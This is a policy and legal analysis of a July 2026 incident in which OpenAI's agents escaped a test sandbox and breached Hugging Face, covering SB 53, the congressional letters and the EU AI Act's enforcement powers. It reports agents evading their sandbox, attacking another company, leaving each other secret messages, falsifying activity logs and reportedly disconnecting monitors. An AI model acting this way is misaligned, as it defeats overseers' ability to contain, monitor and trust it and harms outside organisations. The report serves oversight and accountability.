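| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
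| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Does not fit, because there was no reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Resembles the conduct the law describes, but not on the scale it requires |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its models, but there was no reported injury |
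| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The second kind depends on how the law defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. But it also requires a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nobody reported losses near that level. A fall in a company's share value would not have counted, because the law expressly excludes lost equity value.

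The fourth kind requires no injury or financial loss, so it comes closest. The independent investigation found that some of the agents left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. An official could reasonably describe the falsified logs as deception to get around monitoring.

On its wording alone, the law's exception probably does not apply to OpenAI's evaluation, although KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" evaluations of that kind. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The models were instructed to attack targets inside the test, but were not instructed to leave it or to mislead the company about what they were doing. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the usual safety filters switched off invites this sort of behaviour.

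The harder question is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that SB 53 does not explain. An official could argue that models able to coordinate an attack on another company are clearly closer to causing a billion-dollar disaster. OpenAI could answer that the breach exposed a fixable flaw in one test environment. The investigators published their report in late August, after Snow had testified. The office did not change its view afterwards, and told Mission Local in September that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

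Reporters could fairly say that the law had not required a report, because the responsible office read it that way and three of the four categories plainly did not fit. There is more doubt about the fourth than the coverage suggested. In practice, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident is reportable. If it decides that one is not, the state may never hear about it and so cannot disagree. California could discuss this breach only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed it.

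The same reading of the law excluded other incidents. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover later incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or an earlier one in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. When KQED reported on the breach in July, other developers had not disclosed anything similar, but KQED noted that this was not evidence that nothing had happened.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. This is plausible because the bill would have made an incident reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, thought mandatory audits and a duty to take precautions could have helped. But an auditor would have had to examine the particular service through which the models escaped and find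 a flaw that was unknown at the time. The audits removed from SB 53 would not have begun until 2030, so keeping them would have made no difference in July 2026.

Wiener regretted the veto but told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. Newsom's spokesperson said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". It provides for an annual review of which models and companies it should cover, but not of how it defines an incident. The reviewers can only make recommendations to the legislature.

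### The Midas Project's allegation

SB 53 might still apply to OpenAI through the framework the company published. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the allegation and the company's response.

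In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier would determine the required safeguards. But the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

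OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explained how those practices matched particular legal requirements. OpenAI had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk under the older policy, so it had not hidden every serious finding.

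OpenAI's answer is weakest on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that danger, so a report based on it could not contain an equivalent result. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of the assessment it had promised if it carried one out, and if it did not, it may have failed to follow its framework. The law lets companies redact sensitive details, but they must normally describe what they removed and why. OpenAI's best defence would probably be that its framework, read as a whole, allows the older assessments to substitute for the new ones.

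This law lets outsiders compare public documents, so The Midas Project could make its allegation without a leak or subpoena. But it could not find out whether OpenAI had privately assessed loss of control, and it could not sue, because only Attorney General Rob Bonta can enforce the law.

No penalty case over the missing tiers had become public by mid-November. If a court counted three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The public nuisance and unfair competition claims that Bonta brought against OpenAI that month do not depend on whether the breach was a critical safety incident.

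### Proposals to strengthen the law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, an AI law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, called OpenAI the first major AI lab to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

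OpenAI proposed defining an incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach without any argument about catastrophic risk. It probably would not have covered another escape that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. That model got past OpenAI's own controls but was not reported to have broken into anyone else's systems. Such an escape would still be a valuable warning for a regulator, because the next model to escape might do something more harmful.

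A developer that helps define an incident also influences which of its failures it must report. OpenAI's request was still a real change of position, because it asked for duties that would apply before release, when SB 53 requires the least. The two AI laws Newsom signed in September concerned outside evaluators rather than incident reporting.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a detailed study of how California should implement SB 53. The study, whose lead writer was Scott Singer of Carnegie, defends the law as a way to gather evidence. It argues that if legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for certainty, serious harm may come first. Requiring companies to disclose their practices should give legislators better information for later laws.

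The study found three main gaps. California needs more people and organisations that can evaluate models, a way to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI systems that speed up their own development by automating AI research. Officials also have practical choices to make, such as how much detail to expect in a framework and which incident reports to examine first.

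Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation has the stronger argument on this point, because SB 53 itself provides little means of verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a model or demand the test results behind a summary. The attorney general can investigate under other state laws, as Bonta did when he subpoenaed OpenAI, but usually needs some reason to do so.

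The study's contributors also had close links to the policy they were assessing. Singer and several others had worked on the California report that inspired SB 53. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. They know the subject well but are not outside critics of the approach, so it carries some weight that they, too, want developers to report more about serious incidents.

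### Audits in Illinois and California, and New York's law

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, as MultiState (2025) noted before the governor signed the bill. It has a shorter reporting deadline, but that helps officials only if the incident is reportable. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied to the breach.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could answer questions that the Midas Project could not, such as whether a company had carried out an assessment it never published. But OpenAI limited the outside investigators of the breach to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor who accepted similar limits could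 approve a company's paperwork without learning much about its conduct.

California has regulated the people who do audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Neither law makes developers hire an evaluator, judging by Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading companies, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

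Illinois requires audits, and California is deciding who is qualified to do them and what they should involve, so each state has part of a working system. Both will have to deal with evaluators signing contracts with the companies they evaluate, which Bauer-Kahan, who backed the California bills, called a potential conflict of interest. An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if it is listed on a registry.

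### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override all of these laws by deciding that only the federal government may regulate frontier developers. Lawyers call this pre-emption, and it is possible because a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law under the US Constitution. In mid-2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which companies including OpenAI supported, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

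President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025. The order included a plan for the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. Broadband Breakfast reported that Wiener called it "outrageous" for the administration to do nothing about AI risk while telling states to do nothing either.

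The administration later became more interested in federal oversight. By May 2026 it was considering reviewing new models before release, though the reviews would not necessarily have let officials block a model, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. In September the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, and in November Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53.

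Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by complying with a federal standard, if that standard is at least as strict. Congress would not have to respect that condition and could replace the state laws with something weaker.

Even a federal law copied from SB 53 could reduce oversight in some states. Wiener has said SB 53 would make a good national standard, and companies would find one set of rules easier to follow than several. But if Congress adopted the bill's text and barred states from going further, Illinois would lose its audits, and no state could add incidents like the Hugging Face breach to the list that developers must report.

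## The Hugging Face breach and the inquiries by legislators, July to October 2026

California officials had concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, so legislators had to ask the company for any information it had not published. Members of Congress sent OpenAI at least six letters between 31 July and 29 October 2026, none of them a subpoena. In one letter, members asked whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. Lawmakers later said OpenAI's reply did not mention two employees who had reportedly warned the company months earlier.

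### What happened and when it became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards because it expected the models to stay inside a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. The models got out, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI kept for internal use carried out most of this activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

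The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step human instructions. METR and Redwood Research found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. MeriTalk reported that the attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal answers.

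The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company announced it on 16 July and blamed an "autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI's staff found clues in their logs only over the following weekend, and the two companies first spoke around 20 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which drew on Reuters' reporting. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

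OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that the trouble had started much earlier. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the open internet. The company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

### The employees' warnings

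The New York Times reported on 29 September that, months before the breach, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated copy of the article.

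The reporters saw messages from the exchange, but they relied on the employees for the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. The headline says that OpenAI ignored the employees, but the newspaper reports that executives answered them and gave a reason, so "overruled" would be more accurate.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In his published comments, he neither confirmed nor denied the email exchange. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI denies the claims.

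Good evidence supports what the employees said about the monitoring. Reuters reported in July that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system, which it did not monitor by default. According to Metz and Stone, OpenAI itself said in its August report that the models had lacked systems that automatically review and block risky activity.

Whether better monitoring would have prevented the breach is less clear. On 29 October, OpenAI said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). This suggests that staff could have had time to intervene, but a replay is an easier test than a live evaluation because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong.

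Some outside researchers described a similar reception. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Pusateri said OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported.

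The executives' reply could matter more in court than in Congress, because it would help show what managers knew and when. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) predicted that the story would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued OpenAI over harm caused by its agents.

### What Casar's first letter asked

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members wrote to Sam Altman on 10 August. They called on OpenAI to release its logs of the incident and answer 23 questions, many with several parts, by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked when the agents first got online, how often this had happened before, what data the models had kept and what OpenAI still did not know.

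In Question 6, the members asked whether "internal or external actors" had warned OpenAI that it was "at risk of such an incident" and, if so, what the company had done about it and why that had not been enough. They asked this seven weeks before the Times reported the emails.

The question addressed the right issue, but its wording allowed OpenAI to answer narrowly. The employees had reportedly complained about weak monitoring, and the article does not say they predicted an attack on another company, so OpenAI could argue that they had not warned of "such an incident". The members also did not ask for copies of any warnings or the names of the people who received them.

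Question 8 of the letter asked whether OpenAI had monitored these models as closely as others it tested before release, and whether it really left models under evaluation unmonitored by default. The question did not ask whether any staff had objected, and the letter did not ask which executives had decided how much monitoring the tests needed or how OpenAI treated employees who raised concerns.

Almost all the records the members requested were logs, instructions given to the models, and traces of the models' reasoning. Their other requests were for explanations. They could have asked for all messages since January in which staff had questioned the monitoring of models under test, along with any replies. That request would have covered the two employees' emails if the emails were sent in that period. OpenAI could still have refused, but it could not have satisfied the request with a general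 account of the incident.

### What came back

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Much of the reply pointed to material that was already public, including a conference presentation, a blog post and the outside assessment, as Casar (2026) noted in his response of 2 September.

OpenAI also described its plans to shut down misbehaving models automatically. In the meantime, alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who would pause a model's activity unless they established within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company had also already published this plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

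Accounts differ on whether the members received any logs. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had provided some, but Casar wrote that the company had "failed to release the logs", and The Next Web also reported that it sent none. Casar's account is more reliable because he received the reply himself. If he is right, the members learned very little new from their letter.

Casar listed nine subjects on which OpenAI's reply was still incomplete. The company had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, although a footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". It had not addressed reports that models had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. It also had not explained how it had rated the models' capabilities beforehand, or what had happened to the login details and data the models took.

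Casar's list did not include the staff warnings. He had studied the reply closely enough to quote a footnote, but in September he did not object that question 6 had gone unanswered. A missing answer is easy to overlook among 23 questions when nobody has revealed that there was something to report. Lawmakers raised the omission in their letter of 29 October, after the Times had reported the emails.

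Some of the omissions had plausible explanations. Casar complained that the reply did not name any government agency that OpenAI had shared information with. But a spokesperson had said in July that the company was in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

OpenAI may also have been unable to give a complete count of earlier incidents. In September it disclosed that a review had found more undetected cases of unauthorised internet access. It could still have given Casar the number it knew about and told him the review was unfinished.

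Casar had sent Anthropic a similar request on 10 August, after the company disclosed that its own models had hacked other organisations. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* that Anthropic had also sent some information but no logs, and had not fully answered most of the questions. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to respond more fully.

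The letter probably did not cause OpenAI to publish its technical report either. The report appeared two days after Casar's deadline, but the company had promised on 21 July to share its findings once the investigation was complete.

### Blumenthal, Hawley and other members

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote separately to OpenAI on 9 September. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was in the minority party. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote as a subcommittee chair and called his inquiry an investigation.

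| | Casar | Blumenthal | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 24 August | 24 September | 1 October |
| Questions | 23 | 7 | 16, plus a wide range of documents |
| Main subjects | How the breach unfolded, earlier escapes and monitoring | Agents' use of outside websites, limits on the outside assessment and the release of GPT-6 Astra | Why testing continued, and every earlier escape since OpenAI's founding |
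| Request most likely to reach the staff warnings | Whether anyone had warned of such an incident | When the safety committee learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected its advice | Internal communications and the reasons for leaders' decisions |
| Known response | A partial reply on 31 August | None reported | A statement to the press |

Blumenthal (2026) based his letter largely on events that had become public since Casar first wrote. Researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had failed to notice the posts and when it learned that its agents were using other sites. He also asked whether the company had denied the outside investigators any information.

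He also asked about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing six days earlier. He wrote that OpenAI itself had described the model as "less monitorable" than its predecessors, and asked why the company had released it so soon after its agents had evaded safeguards.

Blumenthal's most useful questions for other officials were about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is central to the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Not For Private Gain could not find out from public sources what the committee had done before the breach. An answer with dates would help the attorneys general judge whether the 2025 conditions were working.

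Hawley asked for more of OpenAI's internal records than the other two did. CyberScoop reported that he sought internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that he requested documents on the company's policies and procedures more broadly. Depending on how far back the request reached, OpenAI's lawyers might have had to decide whether it covered the two employees' emails. The Times published its story two days before his deadline, which would have made the emails harder to leave out.

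In his letter, Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents "were exhibiting rogue behavior" and letting the evaluations continue. The strength of this charge depends on what the company allegedly knew. OpenAI confirmed in its own report that staff knew in May that models were getting onto the internet. Casar wrote that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the evaluations continued each time.

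The published timeline does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Staff appear to have connected the agents to the attack several days after it ended. The records Hawley requested could show who saw the earlier alerts and what they thought the alerts meant.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded to inquiries from Hawley and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, by saying the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Public reporting does not make clear whether OpenAI sent Hawley or Blumenthal written answers by their deadlines. Mother Jones was sceptical from the start, given the company's record with House members, and described Hawley's investigation as a mild concession to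 public anger about AI.

Van Hollen called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. His request was no more binding than the others, but those agencies have specialists who could judge technical evidence, and a senator's office usually does not.

The first of the six letters, sent on 31 July, came from Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, the two senior members of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked for a briefing on why OpenAI had failed to detect and stop the activity as it happened. Members can press for details in a briefing in a way they cannot by letter, but a briefing may leave no public record of what the company told them.

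Blumenthal and Hawley had also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would require developers to submit information about advanced systems to the Department of Energy before deploying them, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2026). The department would also collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. Officials would then already have some information when an incident occurred. But a requirement that applies only to deployment might not cover a model like the one behind most of the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

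### How a request becomes a subpoena

Casar's and Blumenthal's letters had no legal force because the power to compel evidence belongs to the House and the Senate, not to individual members. Each chamber delegates that power to its committees, which the majority party controls. A minority member can propose a subpoena, but the proposal fails unless some of the majority support it.

The minority cannot schedule an official hearing either. On 10 August Casar and 18 other members asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). House rules let the minority call its own witnesses at a committee hearing, but the majority must first decide to hold one.

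Hawley was closer to being able to compel the company to produce documents, since he could probably have turned his request into a subpoena with one colleague's agreement. Many committee investigations begin with a voluntary request because the company may simply comply, and if it refuses, the committee can cite the refusal to justify a subpoena.

A subpoena might not have produced the documents quickly. Companies usually negotiate over how far back a search must go, whose messages it covers and how to protect trade secrets. A narrow subpoena for messages about monitoring would leave less to negotiate than a demand for everything connected with the breach.

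If a company still refuses, the full House or Senate must approve any criminal referral for contempt, and the Senate must vote to authorise a civil suit. The company can therefore hold out against a single chair until a majority of the chamber votes to act.

The party that won each chamber in the November 2026 elections will chair that chamber's committees from January 2027. If Democrats won the House, a Democrat would chair the Oversight Committee, on which Casar sits, and could subpoena OpenAI without Republican consent. Otherwise, Casar would still depend on Republican chairs.

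A Democratic majority in the Senate would help Blumenthal most. He has been the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose chair can issue a subpoena without the other party's agreement. A Republican majority would let Hawley continue his inquiry as a chair if he kept the post.

House inquiries face a further deadline, because House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends. A company that received one in late 2026 could delay until January and see whether the new majority reissued it. The Senate treats itself as a continuing body, so delay is a less reliable defence against its subpoenas.

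### Coxon's resignation and the New York City Council hearing

The day before Hawley and Blumenthal wrote, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He said he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

Coxon's warning quickly became part of the debate over OpenAI, even though he was leaving a different company. The Washington Examiner reported that Hawley had opened his investigation in light of Coxon's concerns, but the reported contents of Hawley's letter suggest they had a more limited influence. The letter's specific allegations came from the outside assessment of the breach, and the reports of Coxon's statement add no facts about what happened in July. He probably made it easier for senators to get attention for an inquiry that already had its own evidence.

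That same week Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar agreed to sponsor the House version. ABC News noted that Congress had done little to follow up on a bipartisan Senate group's 2024 recommendation to spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards.

Coxon could have given officials more useful evidence under questioning than he did in a post. A committee could have asked which decisions he had seen, who made them and which documents recorded them. It could also have subpoenaed him even if he was willing to appear. A confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse a witness from obeying a congressional subpoena, so being subpoenaed can make it safer for a former employee to answer in detail.

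The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk in October 2026. A city council can put witnesses' warnings on the public record, but it has little authority over how developers train or test their models. Its investigative powers concern the city's own affairs, and it does not enforce New York's RAISE Act, which is a state law. The council has more influence over the city's use of AI because it can pass rules for the systems that city agencies buy.

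A witness before the council can still help officials elsewhere. If the witness names a cancelled test or an internal memo, a state attorney general can subpoena the records and a congressional committee can request them. A general warning that companies are moving too fast gives these officials much less to ask for.

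## Binding requests in the European Union and inquiries in Britain and Australia in 2026

Members of Congress could only ask OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. The European Commission gained the power to demand answers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, sent the first binding requests that month. By 9 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions but had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine.

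Britain had no such law, but its government testers had examined a model that the Commission was still trying to access. Australia held a parliamentary hearing after an OpenAI agent opened files on a government health portal.

### The Commission's powers over developers

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Every developer must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Further duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts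 with AI lab security requests*.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, which are to ask questions, run tests and issue orders. Fines can back each one. The table follows the official text, including the European Commission's *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
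| 91 | Demand documents and information | To assess whether the company complies, or when the Act's panel of scientific advisers makes a justified request | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | When the company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office must first consult a board of member states, and the Commission must give reasons for requesting access |
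| 93 | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate"; an order for safeguards needs a serious concern that an evaluation has substantiated | The company can offer commitments, which may end the case |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the company intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, answers badly, or refuses access or a required measure | It sees the preliminary findings and can reply; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

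The Commission can demand information that bears on compliance without suspecting a violation, whereas the FTC must suspect one first. The Commission can therefore ask how a company isolates its test systems before anything has gone wrong.

Outside experts can also prompt the Commission to act. Sixty independent specialists on the Scientific Panel advise the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A third of the panel's members can authorise a request for information, and a simple majority can issue an alert about a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert gives the Commission grounds to evaluate the model, but the Commission decides whether to evaluate it.

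Article 91 differs from a letter from Congress mainly in its penalty for a poor answer. OpenAI faced no penalty for leaving gaps in its reply to Greg Casar. If it negligently or deliberately gave the Commission an incomplete or misleading answer, it could be fined for that alone. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. But officials have to notice an omission first, and the AI Office could miss one as easily as Casar did.

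Article 93 lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and European representatives, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. To make a developer strengthen weak safeguards, the Commission would therefore probably have to evaluate the model first. It could fine the developer without an evaluation, and it could also restrict sales of the model, because the article sets no separate condition for a restriction.

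The AI Office can talk to a company informally before requesting information, access or changes, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the company offers safeguards during talks about changes, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Both sides might prefer that to years in court. Companies also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* notes. Under that law, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure.

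To use these powers, officials need specialists who can judge the answers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In March, The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had quietly hired outside specialists, including METR, to help regulators spot signs that models might evade human oversight. Few organisations can do this work, so regulators and developers are likely to rely on the same ones, as they have with METR.

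### The requests of August and November

Until August, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, after the EU had sought access for months.

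Both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before they became public, according to officials cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The officials expected more information from both and said they would consider whether to follow up formally.

They did so in late August, as part of a wider set of requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of questions. One concerned model security, independent evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The other concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

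Sources disagree on how many companies received each set of questions. An article by lawyers on Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions. Her figures are more plausible because they roughly match the total of more than 30 companies that the Commission had confirmed.

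The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* also lists Google. The Commission also sent companies guidance on carrying out outside evaluations, because Virkkunen thought that advanced models had become hard to assess without enough time and expertise. Every request must set a deadline, but these reports do not give one.

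In mid-October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report and said that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient before it sent its requests. The outlet had not independently verified this.

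The October reports probably described the August requests rather than a new round, since the subjects were the same and Virkkunen later presented questions about the incidents themselves as a further step. The word "investigating" also overstated how far the case had gone. A request for information comes before any formal proceedings, and in November Virkkunen still spoke of an investigation as something the Commission could open.

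She announced the further step in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office was analysing companies' answers to the first safety questions. On 6 November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had taken place in Europe, and which models had caused them.

These are basic questions for a regulator to be asking almost four months after the breach. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give it an overall picture. The office had learned of some cases from the press. A company that reports each incident it considers serious can meet its duty without giving a total, and its regulator may not notice what it has left out.

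The companies may not know the total either. Virkkunen said that they were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and OpenAI supported her point in September when it found more cases that it had previously missed. Regulators can fine a company for withholding a figure or failing to look for it properly, but the threat of a fine cannot recover logs that the company never kept.

OpenAI did not fully answer a similar question from Casar, but the Commission could fine a company that does not fully answer its question. Members of Congress might not see the reply, however, because companies usually give regulators such information in confidence.

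### Models in testing, inside companies and outside Europe

The Commission may have trouble proving that the AI Act covered the breach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. Constantin reported that lawyers think this exclusion means the Act does not cover testing.

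A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

This distinction makes practical sense, but it is hard to find in the text. Placing a model on the market ordinarily means supplying it to others as part of a business, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The problem is greatest for the internal research model behind most of the July attack. A court might decide that the exception protects only contained research, or that legislators wrote a rule about products and the Commission cannot extend it to accidents.

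Virkkunen has taken a broader position than her official. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported her saying that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her position is easier to defend for a model that a company later releases than for one that stays inside the company, because a company that releases a model must have assessed its risks.

The AI Act can apply to models used only inside the company that developed them. A model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). An exception covers models used for purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

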